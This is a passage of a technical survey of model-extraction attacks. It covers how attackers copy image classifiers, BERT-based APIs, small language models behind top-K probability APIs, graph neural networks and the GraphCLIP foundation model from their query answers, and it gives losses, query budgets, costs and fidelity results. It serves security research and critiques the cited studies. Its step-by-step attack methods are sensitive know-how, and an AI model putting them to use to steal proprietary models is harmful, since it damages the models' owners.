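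Much of the gap between images and text comes from the query generator's prior training. MAZE's generator starts with no training on real images, while the language models used in text attacks have already been trained on vast amounts of text. An attacker who knows the victim's classes can also use a ready-made image generator. With images from such a generator, Oliynyk and colleagues' surrogate reached 77.3% fidelity to a CIFAR-10 victim using 0.15% as many queries as MAZE.

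## What the service returns and how much it reveals

A query budget limits how many answers an attacker collects, but the service determines what each answer contains. An image classifier may return a hard label or a soft label. Some companies sell embeddings. A language model returns text, sometimes along with the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

### How many bits an answer can hold

A choice among $n$ options holds at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A label from ten classes therefore holds at most 3.3 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds at most 15.6, so a 200-token answer holds at most about 3,100 bits. For numerical answers, the limit is the number of bits used to store them, assumed to be 32 per number in the table.

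| Answer | Calculation | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label, 10 classes | $\log_2 10$ | 3.3 |
| Soft label, 10 classes | 9 numbers (the tenth follows from the sum) | 288 |
| Text of 200 tokens | $200\times15.6$ | 3,100 |
| Embedding with 256 values | 256 numbers | 8,192 |
| Probabilities of all 50,000 possible next tokens | 49,999 numbers | 1.6 million |

Actual answers contain less information than the maximum possible. If a victim model puts 90% of an attacker's images in one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, a hard label carries about 0.8 bits on average.

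Text carries much less information than its limit because the preceding words make some continuations much more likely than others. A token to which the reader gave probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the earlier example, "Paris" had a probability of 0.87 after "The capital of France is", so it carries 0.2 bits for a reader who already knew that probability.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured the next-token probabilities of a small language model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The 20 most likely tokens accounted for 82.4% of the probability on average. A reader who predicts as well as the model would therefore get at most 7.3 bits per token, even if the probability were spread evenly within those 20 and evenly over the rest. The limit for a vocabulary of this size is 17.2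 bits. When the victim model samples its tokens, some of the bits a reader gets come from the random draw and reveal nothing about the model's weights.

### Hard and soft labels

For the hard-label test by Atli and colleagues described earlier, the table gives each surrogate's accuracy as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Classes | Full probabilities | Top class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
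| Birds | 200 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Retinas | 5 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The bird surrogate with full probabilities did worse here than in their replication of Knockoff Nets, where it reached 0.91, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either column alone. Many commercial services return something between the two extremes in the table. At the time, Clarifai returned its top 10 labels and Google Cloud Vision up to 20 out of more than 10,000. Atli and colleagues expected such lists to weaken the attack as well, but the table covers only the extremes.

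Hard labels hurt the attacker most when the queries are unrelated to the victim's task. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier from its hard labels and got 71.2% fidelity with CIFAR-10 pictures as queries, but only 19.2% with pictures of house numbers. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. This explains how Oliynyk and colleagues reached around 90% fidelity with hard labels, since their best results came from relevant pictures.

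On graphs, DeFazio and Ramesh got higher fidelity from hard labels, but they call the result preliminary and give no figures.

One possible reason is that their attacker can't see all the nodes that influence the victim's answers. Suppose the victim would give a node a probability of 0.9 for "theory" based on the visible neighbours, but hidden ones lower it to 0.6. A surrogate trained on the soft label has to fit a drop that its own data can't explain, whereas the hard label is "theory" either way. If this is the cause, the finding would not carry over to images, because there the attacker sees the entire input.

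The attack does use the probabilities to guess what the hidden neighbours look like. It compares each node in the neighbourhood with the node at the centre. If an outer node has a probability of 0.5 for "theory" and the centre only 0.2, its hidden neighbours probably include papers on theory. The attack multiplies the difference by two and by the node's number of links, so an outer node with five links gets three invented "theory" neighbours. These exist only in the surrogate's training data and require no queries. DeFazio and Ramesh also tried adding the nodes' true labels to the loss, which did not improve fidelity.

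### Probabilities, embeddings and plots from graph models

Shen and colleagues compared three kinds of answer from inductive GNNs: a probability for each class, the node's embedding (64, 128 or 256 values), and the node's position on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which places similar embeddings close together. For each kind of answer, the attacker either has the edges between the query nodes or doesn't, which makes six attacks.

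All six use the same loss, which treats every answer as a plain vector. With $r_v$ for the victim's answer about node $v$, $h_v$ for the surrogate's output and $n$ query nodes, the surrogate minimises the average distance between them:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{v}\lVert h_v-r_v\rVert .$$

If the victim gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance between them is about 0.24. The loss doesn't need probabilities, so it works equally well for an embedding or a point on a plot. Neither of these outputs includes a class prediction, so in those cases the attack freezes the surrogate and trains a small classifier on top of it, using the true labels of the query nodes.

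An attacker who has the nodes but not the edges first links each node to the 24 others with the most similar features. A program called IDGL then adjusts these links so that a GNN can classify the nodes well, and the attacker submits the resulting graph to the victim. On Citeseer, a surrogate trained on embeddings was 87.9% accurate with IDGL's links, 73.7% with links to similar nodes and 41.1% with random links.

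The table gives fidelity in per cent for GIN victims and GraphSAGE surrogates. DBLP is another citation network, ACM links papers that share an author, Coauthor links researchers, and Amazon links products bought together.

| Graph | Plot, edges | Probabilities, edges | Embeddings, edges | Plot, no edges | Probabilities, no edges | Embeddings, no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 72.7 | 79.9 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
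| Pubmed | 84.6 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Citeseer | 66.8 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 86.2 | 85.0 |
| Coauthor | 84.9 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 86.6 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| ACM | 86.8 | 88.9 | 87.4 | 84.2 | 89.9 | 87.7 |
| Amazon | 67.6 | 77.8 | 84.6 | 64.0 | 76.7 | 73.4 |

The number of values the service returns predicts these results poorly. Pubmed has three classes, so its probabilities contain only two independent numbers, the same as a point on the plot, yet probabilities give 90.3% fidelity and the plot gives 84.6%. An embedding has many more values but adds only 0.3 points. Across all victims, including GAT and GraphSAGE, embeddings beat probabilities in 11 of 18 comparisons with edges. The plot is probably less useful because t-SNE arranges all the nodes together, so a node's position depends on which others are in the plot.

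Surrogates often did slightly better without the real edges. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because real graphs contain noise, while the edges IDGL produces suit the classification task. It also helps that the victim computes its answers from the edges the attacker submits, so both models work from the same graph and avoid the contradictions that hidden edges cause.

The attacker's true labels make it hard to tell how much the victim's answers contribute. The victim trained on 20% of each graph, and the attacker queried another 30%. On Pubmed, that gives the attacker about 5,900 labelled nodes, compared with 3,900 for the victim's owner. An attacker with that many labels could train a good model without sending any queries. Shen and colleagues compare their 90.3% with the 81.8% of Wu and colleagues' Attack-3, which sends no queries. However, Attack-3 copied a different kind of victim.

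Another problem is that Shen and colleagues' published code drew test nodes from the whole graph, so some had already appeared in training. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* and reran the attacks with separate test nodes. The GIN victims' accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower than in the original experiments, but fidelity on Pubmed hardly changed, at 91.4% from probabilities, 91.1% from embeddings and 84.8% from the plot.

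### Contrastive training, from images to graphs

An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding without naming a class, and customers train small classifiers on the embeddings. Sha and colleagues first copied such encoders by minimising the squared difference between the victim's and the surrogate's embeddings. Querying with pictures of house numbers gave 50.7% fidelity on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.2% from hard labels. With queries from STL10, another set of animal and vehicle pictures, accuracy was 50.0% from embeddings and 35.9% from probabilities. As on graphs, the comparison favours embeddings, because the copied encoder can be measured only after a classifier is trained on its embeddings with true labels.

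Cont-Steal, the attack that Sha and colleagues propose, also makes use of the relations between embeddings. It makes two randomly altered versions of each picture and gives one to the victim and the other to the surrogate. Let $t_i$ and $s_i$ be their embeddings for picture $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For a batch of $N$ pictures, the loss for picture $i$ is

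$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_k)/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The numerator rewards the surrogate for matching the victim's embedding of the same picture. The denominator penalises similarity to either model's embeddings of other pictures.

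In a batch of two pictures with $\tau=1$, the loss for the first picture is 0.67 if the surrogate's embedding of it has a similarity of 0.9 to the victim's embedding of the same picture, 0.1 to the victim's embedding of the second picture and 0.2 to the surrogate's own embedding of the second. If all three similarities are 0.9, the loss rises to 1.10, although the match with the victim is just as good. Squared difference would not penalize the surrogate for confusing the two pictures. In Sha and colleagues' batches of 128, each of the victim's answers serves as the target for one picture and as a contrast for 127 others, so the attacker gets more training signal from each query.

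Cont-Steal helped most when the queries came from a different dataset than the encoder's training data. Against an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with MoCo, it reached 84.1% fidelity using STL10 queries, compared with 47.9% for squared difference. For an encoder trained with SimCLR, the gain was 5.5 points with CIFAR-10 queries and more than 20 with STL10. Copying the SimCLR encoder cost $11.83, including $10 for queries at $1 per thousand, and took 0.62 hours of computing. Training it from scratch cost $58.68 and took 20 hours.

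Dziedzic and colleagues used similar losses in 2022 to copy an encoder trained on ImageNet. According to *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022), their attack needed fewer than a fifth of the queries required for training.

Podhajski and colleagues applied the contrastive loss to Shen and colleagues' setting, using nodes instead of images. They had to replace the image alterations with changes suited to graphs. Their attack hides some features, drops some edges, and adjusts the edges in a way that changes sharp differences between neighbours more than gradual trends across the graph. It alters only the surrogate's copy of the graph, so the attacker can make many versions from one set of answers.

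On Citeseer, when the victim returned probabilities or embeddings, the new attack matched the best earlier surrogate with half as many queries, about 630 nodes instead of 1,270. When the victim returned plots, two of the three surrogate architectures needed nearly the full number. The plotted embedding results are for a GIN victim, against which the new attack also did much better at equal query budgets. On ACM, for example, it raised a GraphSAGE surrogate's fidelity to a GIN victim from 79.3% to 92.8% with probabilities.

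The improvement did not extend to every victim. Podhajski and colleagues' own fidelity results contradict their claim to beat the earlier attack on all benchmarks. With GAT victims that returned probabilities or embeddings, the new attack had lower fidelity in all 24 comparisons on DBLP, Pubmed, Citeseer and Amazon when the attacker had the edges. On Pubmed, the accuracy of a GIN surrogate trained on probabilities rose from 84.0% to 85.2%, while its fidelity fell from 91.2% to 87.4%.

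This is probably because the loss trains the surrogate to give the same answer for altered versions of a node, even where the victim would change its answer. The surrogate becomes more robust but loses some of the victim's peculiarities. If so, contrastive training suits an attacker who wants an accurate model better than one who wants to study the victim's errors.

The loss would work on sentence embeddings, which Cohere and OpenAI also sell, because it requires only vectors. The alterations are harder to carry over because text can't be changed in small, continuous steps as images can. Sha and colleagues tested only image encoders, so their results don't show how many queries it would take to extract a sentence encoder.

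### Hiding token probabilities

An API that returns token probabilities usually gives only the top $K$, often 5 or 20. An attacker who had probabilities for the whole vocabulary could compute part of the model's weights directly. Nie and colleagues worked out how much uncertainty the top-$K$ list leaves about the full distribution.

How much the list of most likely tokens reveals depends on whether the API returns probabilities or raw logits. With probabilities or their logarithms, the attacker can calculate the total probability of the unlisted tokens. If the listed probabilities add up to 0.82, the unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.18, but the attacker doesn't know how it is divided among them. Raw logits reveal less, because converting them to probabilities requires a sum over all tokens, including the unlisted ones. The attacker knows only that no unlisted token has a higher logit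 than the last token on the list.

In the example with "Paris" at logit 5, "Lyon" at 3 and "a" at 1, suppose the API returns the first two logits. The hidden logit can be at most 3, so the probability of "a" lies between 0 and 0.11. Its true value is 0.02. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, all 49,998 hidden ones could have a logit of up to 3, and together they could then have more than 99.9% of the probability. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the maximum hidden share is

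$$U_K=\frac{(V-K)\,e^{z_K}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}+(V-K)\,e^{z_K}},$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the listed logits in descending order. Nie and colleagues prove that $U_K$ is also the greatest possible distance between two distributions that fit the same list, measured as half the sum of the differences in probability.

On a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the uncertainty $U_K$ averaged 0.984 for 5 tokens, 0.908 for 20 and 0.809 for 100 with an API that returns raw logits. Many services return normalised log-probabilities instead, which lowers the average for 20 tokens to 0.176.

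An attacker who knows the public model from which the owner trained the victim can narrow the range further if training changed that model little. With 20 raw logits, the uncertainty would fall from 0.908 to 0.492 if no hidden logit had risen by more than 1. In this victim, however, the largest rise at a typical position was 4.25.

Nie and colleagues also tested how much of a skill the surrogate acquires from different answers. Training on math word problems had raised the victim's accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The surrogates started from the same public model as the victim and used questions from the same collection. The table shows what share of the victim's improvement they recovered.

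| Answer from the victim | Surrogate's accuracy | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K probabilities | 8.8% | 12% |
| All probabilities | 26.9% | 56% |
| Written solutions | 43.0% | 96% |

The surrogate learned far more from the victim's written solutions than from its probabilities, although a token of text holds at most 17 bits and a full list of probabilities holds millions. This is because the victim supplied probabilities only for tokens in the questions in the first two attacks, so the surrogate never saw how the victim would solve them. An attacker who can repeatedly append a likely token to the prompt and query again can also obtain solutions from the probabilities.

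Top-K probabilities can also yield more than 12%. A surrogate trained on them with Wikipedia text recovered 28%, even though it matched the victim's full distribution less closely than a surrogate that had received no answers from the victim. Nie and colleagues point out that this kind of training preserves the victim's most likely token well and mainly distorts the unlikely ones.

Hiding probabilities made no clear difference when the victim's skill was programming. Surrogates trained on top-K probabilities recovered 46% of the improvement, compared with 44% for those trained on all probabilities. Surrogates trained on written programs again recovered essentially all of it. These tests of skill used only 0.6-billion-parameter models with identical starting points. When Nie and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter surrogate to match a 1.7-billion-parameter victim on Wikipedia text,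 top-K probabilities gave no improvement over training without the victim, but full probabilities reduced the divergence from 0.559 to 0.512.

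## Starting the copy from a pretrained model

Nie and colleagues' surrogates started from the same public language model as their victim, so they only had to learn what the victim's extra training had added. Many attackers have a similar advantage because they can download the same model the victim's owner started from. Owners often take a model that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, add a new final layer and continue training on their own labelled data, which is known as fine-tuning.

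BERT, which Google trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text, is a common starting point for text models. It turns a sequence of words into vectors, each depending on the whole sequence. The larger version, BERT-large, has 24 layers and about 340 million weights. To classify sentences into two classes, the owner adds a layer with 1,024 weights and a bias for each class, or 2,050 numbers in all. Fine-tuning sets these numbers and slightly adjusts the pretrained weights. The downloaded model already supplies general knowledge of the language, so the attacker only has to learn the new layer and the adjustments from the victim's answers.

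### Nonsense queries against BERT

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested how far this advantage goes. They fine-tuned BERT-large on four tasks and copied each victim into another BERT-large without using any of the victim's training data. SST2 is the film-review task described earlier. In MNLI, the model decides whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question. In BoolQ, it uses a paragraph to answer a yes-or-no question.

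The attacker sent either random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real Wikipedia text. One random query for SST2 was "Treasury constant instance border. v inspiration", which the victim model classified as positive with 85% probability.

Attacks on tasks with two-part inputs need a rule that relates the parts. For MNLI, the attack makes the hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing three of its words. This drew a mixture of answers from the victim and gave a surrogate with 76.0% accuracy, which rose to 77.8% when the attack was restricted to common words. Pairs of unrelated Wikipedia sentences gave only 52.0%, because the victim almost never answered that the premise implied the hypothesis. Shuffling the premise's words to make the hypothesis gave 56.1%, because the victim then usually answered that the premise implied it.

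For SQuAD and BoolQ, the attack makes each question by drawing 5 to 15 words from the paragraph and putting a word such as "what" or "is" in front. It also adds a question mark to SQuAD questions. One question, made from a Wikipedia paragraph about a military evacuation in 1915, was "For The proximity to the from untenable more?", and the victim answered "Ottoman forces". Leaving out the opening word and the question mark lowered the surrogate's SQuAD score from 79.1 to 71.0 with random paragraphs and from 86.1 to 81.7 with Wikipedia paragraphs.

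SQuAD scores measure the word overlap between two answers as $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$. When a model's answer is compared with the correct one, $P$ is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that are in the model's. If the correct answer is "Ottoman forces" and a model answers "forces", then $P=1$, $R=0.5$ and the score is 0.67. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100, and percentages for the other tasks. Krishna and colleagues call fidelity "agreement".

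| Task | Queries | Cost | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy, random words | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Fidelity, random words | Fidelity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | – | 66.8 | – | 72.5 |
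| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | – | 72.7 | – | 84.7 |

The costs are based on Google's prices for text analysis. Google sold no service for the last three tasks, so their costs are extrapolations. An attacker might pay less by spreading queries over several free accounts.

BoolQ was the hardest to copy. Training on random words failed entirely, and 66.8% accuracy is only slightly better than the 62.1% from always giving the more common answer. Hard labels made little difference on the three classification tasks, lowering accuracy by at most 0.8 points with Wikipedia queries, probably because these tasks have only two or three classes.

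Experiments with fewer queries show how much BERT's pretraining contributes. With about 6,700 Wikipedia queries, a tenth of the number in the table, the SST2 surrogate reached 89.6%, compared with 90.4% for a BERT-large trained on the same number of real, labelled reviews. On MNLI, however, pretraining did not make up for the lack of realistic sentence pairs. Almost four million Wikipedia queries, ten times the original number, gave only 79.3%, while a tenth of the real data gave 81.9%.

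The surrogates learned to answer questions but copied few of the victim's particular errors or other peculiarities. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD models on the real data, changing only the random seed. On the development set, which served as test data, these models had an agreement score of 90.4 with one another, compared with 86.6 between the Wikipedia surrogate and its victim. On new Wikipedia queries, the surrogate and victim scored 59.2, not far above the 53.0 for the separately trained models.

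Nonsense queries on which the five models agreed trained better surrogates than randomly chosen ones. On Wikipedia questions where all five models gave the same answer, human annotators gave that answer only 23% of the time. An attacker has only one victim model, so Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement among several surrogates instead.

### Does the attack depend on shared pretraining?

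Krishna and colleagues write that the attack was "only made feasible by the shift towards transfer learning methods", meaning fine-tuning pretrained models. Their main evidence comes from using the same queries to train a surrogate that did not start from a pretrained model. This surrogate was QANet, a question-answering network with 1.3 million randomly initialised weights. One version also used GloVe, a public set of pretrained vectors for individual words.

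| Training data for SQuAD | BERT-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions, true answers | 90.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Wikipedia queries, victim's answers | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random words, victim's answers | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

When Wikipedia queries replaced real questions, BERT-large's score fell by 4.5 points, while the score of QANet, which isn't pretrained, fell by 17 to 21. The victim's answers don't explain QANet's drop, since QANet did just as well on real questions with the victim's answers as with the original ones. But QANet also has a different architecture and less than a hundredth of BERT-large's weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of architecture and size.

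The two QANet columns come closer to doing that, because they differ only in the word vectors. GloVe added 9.0 points with real questions, 12.7 with random words and 4.9 with Wikipedia queries. If pretraining mattered especially for nonsense queries, GloVe should have added more with both random words and Wikipedia queries than with real questions, but it did so only with random words. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because word vectors are a much weaker form of pretraining than BERT.

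The surrogate and the victim don't have to start from the same pretrained model. Against a BERT-large victim, a surrogate that started from XLNet, another public language model, scored 89.2 with Wikipedia queries, compared with 86.1 for one that started from BERT-large. XLNet is also 2.2 points better on the real data, so the attacker mostly gains from having a stronger model. Matching the victim's model seems to help when the surrogate is weaker. Surrogates that started from BERT-base, the 12-layer version, were 75.7% accurate on MNLI when they copied a BERT-base victim and 72.5% when they copied BERT-large. Krishna and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose the most powerful model available and treat matching as secondary.

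Extraction doesn't require pretraining, since Kariyappa and colleagues' image surrogates began with random weights. These experiments support only the narrower claim that, on demanding language tasks, an attacker with a strong pretrained model can get useful training data from nonsensical queries.

### Unlabelled images instead of answers

The attackers in Knockoff Nets also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The experiments described earlier don't isolate how much this helped the surrogate, because the main comparisons changed the victim's starting point.

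An attacker with many images but few queries can also learn visual features through semi-supervised learning, which includes the images they never send in training. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on a classifier with 193 million weights, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker queried the classifier on about 130,000 ImageNet photographs, a tenth of the collection, and used the rest without labels.

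The surrogate got a second output layer that predicts whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The attacker knows the right answer without asking the victim. With $R_j$ for the four rotations and $f_{\mathrm{rot}}$ for the new output, the extra loss over $N$ pictures is

$$L_R=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\ell\big(j,\,f_{\mathrm{rot}}(R_j(x_i))\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. To tell whether a dog is upside down, the network has to detect legs and heads, and the same features help it name the dog.

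Jagielski and colleagues scored the surrogates by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five most likely. For a 200-layer surrogate, top-5 accuracy rose from 83.5% with ImageNet's own labels to 84.8% with the victim's answers, and to 86.2% with the rotation loss as well. Adding the rotation loss also raised top-5 fidelity by 1.8 points, but a 50-layer surrogate gained almost nothing from it. The victim's top-5 accuracy was 97.2%, 11 points higher than the best of these copies.

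Semi-supervised learning helped far more on small images. *MixMatch* (2019) introduced a method that guesses a label for each unlabelled picture by averaging the surrogate's predictions on several altered versions of it, then sharpening the average. Squaring and rescaling probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The method also blends pairs of pictures and their labels, much as Dagger blends nodes. As *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) explains, the loss combines cross-entropy on the labelled pictures with the squared differences between predictions and guessed labels on the unlabelled ones.

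Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's training images, either 73,257 pictures of house numbers or 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but not their labels. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity in per cent.

| Victim's task | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Answered images only | 79.3 / 79.5 | 89.5 / 89.9 | 94.3 / 94.7 |
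| House numbers | MixMatch | 95.8 / 96.4 | 96.9 / 97.5 | 97.1 / 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Answered images only | 53.4 / 53.6 | 73.5 / 74.0 | 86.5 / 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.0 / 88.8 | 90.6 / 91.4 | 93.3 / 94.0 |

MixMatch did better with 250 queries than ordinary training did with 4,000. With 4,000 queries, it reached 0.97 of the CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy, while MAZE needed 30 million to reach the same level. But the MixMatch attacker has all the victim's images, while MAZE starts with none. Someone with those images could also label 250 of them by hand and use MixMatch without querying a victim. The experiment therefore shows how few answers an attacker needs in addition to good data, not how much the answers reveal.

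### A graph backbone without queries

Public pretrained models came later to graphs, partly because graphs have no common input format. A pixel means the same thing in every photograph, but the third feature of a node may be an account balance in one graph and a word count in another. What a backbone learns about the features of one of these graphs doesn't apply to the other.

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, mentioned earlier for its attack with small query budgets, Podhajski and colleagues replace the missing public model with a backbone that the attacker produces alone. The victim returns only hard labels. The attacker has many unlabelled nodes from the same dataset as the victim's training data but can query very few of them.

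For inductive victims, the backbone is a graph convolutional network with random weights that the attack never trains. This works because message passing mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours whatever the weights are, and a random transformation usually keeps different mixtures distinct. In earlier research, a small classifier on a random backbone was 93.3% accurate on Reddit, a graph of posts, compared with 94.0% for a trained backbone. The gap was much larger on Cora, where accuracy was 69.3% with a random backbone and 82.3% with a trained one. For transductive victims, the attack therefore first trains the backbone on the attacker's graph with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels.

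The attacker then runs every node through the backbone and groups the resulting vectors into clusters, one for each query in the budget. The grouping uses K-means, which places each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre. The attacker queries the victim on the node closest to each cluster's centre, then trains a small network to predict the victim's labels from the backbone's vectors.

The table gives fidelity in per cent for 100 queries against GraphSAGE victims. CS, like Physics, is a co-author network, Photo links Amazon products, and WikiCS links Wikipedia articles. Shen and colleagues' attack also receives the victim's embeddings.

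| Graph | Whole surrogate trained, random nodes | Random backbone, random nodes | Random backbone, chosen nodes | Shen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 47.0 | 77.0 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| CS | 74.5 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| Physics | 91.1 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 91.6 |
| Photo | 83.3 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| WikiCS | 71.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 81.0 |

The random network used in the first stage contains nothing of the victim, although Podhajski and colleagues describe this stage as obtaining the victim's backbone. Freezing the network can help because 100 labels are too few to train five layers. It helped greatly on Reddit, helped little or not at all on three other graphs, and hurt on Physics. Choosing which nodes to query helped on all five graphs. On WikiCS, Shen and colleagues' earlier attack was more than seven points ahead in fidelity, which contradicts the claim that the new attack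 consistently beats earlier ones.

Clustering worked better than the uncertainty scores common in active learning. Choosing nodes by entropy gave the surrogate 56.4% accuracy on the Physics dataset, compared with 86.0% for random nodes. Oliynyk and colleagues found a similar problem in their image experiments at small budgets.

The transductive attacker could make only ten queries. When the attack used GIN surrogates against a graph convolutional network, they reached 57.7% accuracy on Cora, compared with 83.3% for the victim and 39.1% for a surrogate trained on ten random nodes without self-supervised learning. The corresponding figures were 65.6%, 72.1% and 37.8% on Citeseer, and 69.9%, 80.0% and 57.1% on Pubmed. Cora has seven classes, so ten queries provide little more than one example of each, and most of what the surrogate learns about the graph must come from the unlabelled nodes.

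### Extracting a graph foundation model

A graph foundation model is a large network trained on many graphs so that it can make predictions on graphs outside its training data. GraphCLIP, published in 2025, requires every node to have a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product review. A language model turns these texts into features, which gives all the graphs the same input format.

GraphCLIP has two encoders. The graph encoder turns a node and its surroundings into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. The owner keeps the text encoder fixed, and trains the graph encoder to place each piece of a graph close to a written summary of it. To classify a node $v$, GraphCLIP compares the node's vector $g_V(v)$ with the vectors $Z_k$ of sentences that describe the classes, such as "a paper about deep learning":

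$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g_V(v),Z_k\big).$$

The owner can therefore apply the model to new classes without training it again.

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* describes an attacker who sends the victim pieces of public graphs and receives its graph encoder's embeddings. The attacker trains a new graph encoder to minimise the squared distance to these embeddings, as in Sha and colleagues' first attack on image encoders. The attacker then combines the new encoder with the text encoder, which the study assumes the attacker has because it is typically a public language model. The written summaries are private and expensive to produce, but the attacker doesn't need them because the victim's embeddings reflect them.

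The study supports this with a short proof. Suppose the surrogate's vector is less than $\varepsilon$ from the victim's for every queried node, and each new node is less than $\varepsilon$ from a queried one in both models. Going from the surrogate's vector for the new node to the victim's then takes three steps shorter than $\varepsilon$, so the two vectors are less than $3\varepsilon$ apart. If class vectors have length 1, the gap between two classes' scores differs by less than $6\varepsilon$ between the models, so they must agree when the surrogate's first choice leads by at least $6\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the required lead is 0.06, and the proof doesn't cover nodes with a smaller one.

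The victim was the released GraphCLIP model, which has 128 million trainable weights and took 56 GPU hours to train. The table shows accuracy and fidelity in per cent, averaged over seven graphs that were not in the victim's training data. The victim's average accuracy was 62.4%. In the column headed "Same graphs, most features missing", the attacker knows the features of only 10% of the nodes (1% in the largest graph) and estimates the missing features from neighbouring nodes, as in Wu and colleagues' Attack-0.

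| Surrogate's graph encoder | Queries from the victim's training graphs | Same graphs, most features missing | Queries from other public graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer, 11.1 million weights | 58.1 / 85.8 | 61.4 / 90.4 | 58.9 / 82.8 |
| GAT, 2.9 million weights | 62.0 / 83.0 | 61.7 / 84.2 | 60.4 / 78.6 |
| GCN, 1.0 million weights | 61.8 / 80.2 | 62.6 / 82.2 | 55.1 / 67.8 |

Training the GAT surrogate took a little over two minutes, 0.07% of the victim's training time. The study reports that the surrogate lost an average of 0.15 points of accuracy, but the results for the seven graphs average to a loss of 0.44. That is still small for a network with a fortieth of the victim's weights. The surrogate also worked despite having a different architecture from the victim, as did the mismatched surrogates in the earlier tests on single graphs.

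All three surrogates had higher fidelity when most of the features were missing, which is odd because an attacker who knows less should not do better. The results with complete features may therefore understate the fidelity a well-trained surrogate can reach.

These surrogates copy the victim's errors as well as its skill. With queries from the victim's training graphs and no features missing, the graph transformer agrees with the victim on 85.8% of nodes but is right on only 58.1%, so both give the same wrong answer on at least 27.7%. The victim is wrong on 37.6%, so the surrogate repeats at least about 74% of its errors. Embeddings probably pass on more of the victim's peculiarities than the answers used in Krishna and colleagues' attack do. On SQuAD's real questions, their surrogate agreed with its victim less often than separately trained models agreed with one another.

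Small query budgets worked if the queries were suitable. With 1,000 queries from a large citation network, the GAT surrogate averaged 82.9% fidelity on three related graphs, and with 100 queries it reached 73.2%. When the 1,000 queries came from PubMed, a narrower collection of diabetes papers, fidelity was only 64.3%, even though PubMed was part of the victim's training data.

The study compares its surrogates with the victim but not with the public text encoder alone. An attacker could use that encoder to match a node's text with the class descriptions without querying the victim. Because the study omits this baseline, it is unclear how much of the surrogates' accuracy comes from the victim.

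### Where the three kinds of data still differ

A pretrained backbone makes images and text more alike for an attacker. It turns either into a vector, and the attacker can then choose queries and train a small final layer in the same way for both. Podhajski and colleagues' clustering uses only such vectors, so it would apply to either. Text can't be changed in small continuous steps, but this also matters less, because an attacker who can use random words as queries doesn't need to search for inputs by altering them slightly.

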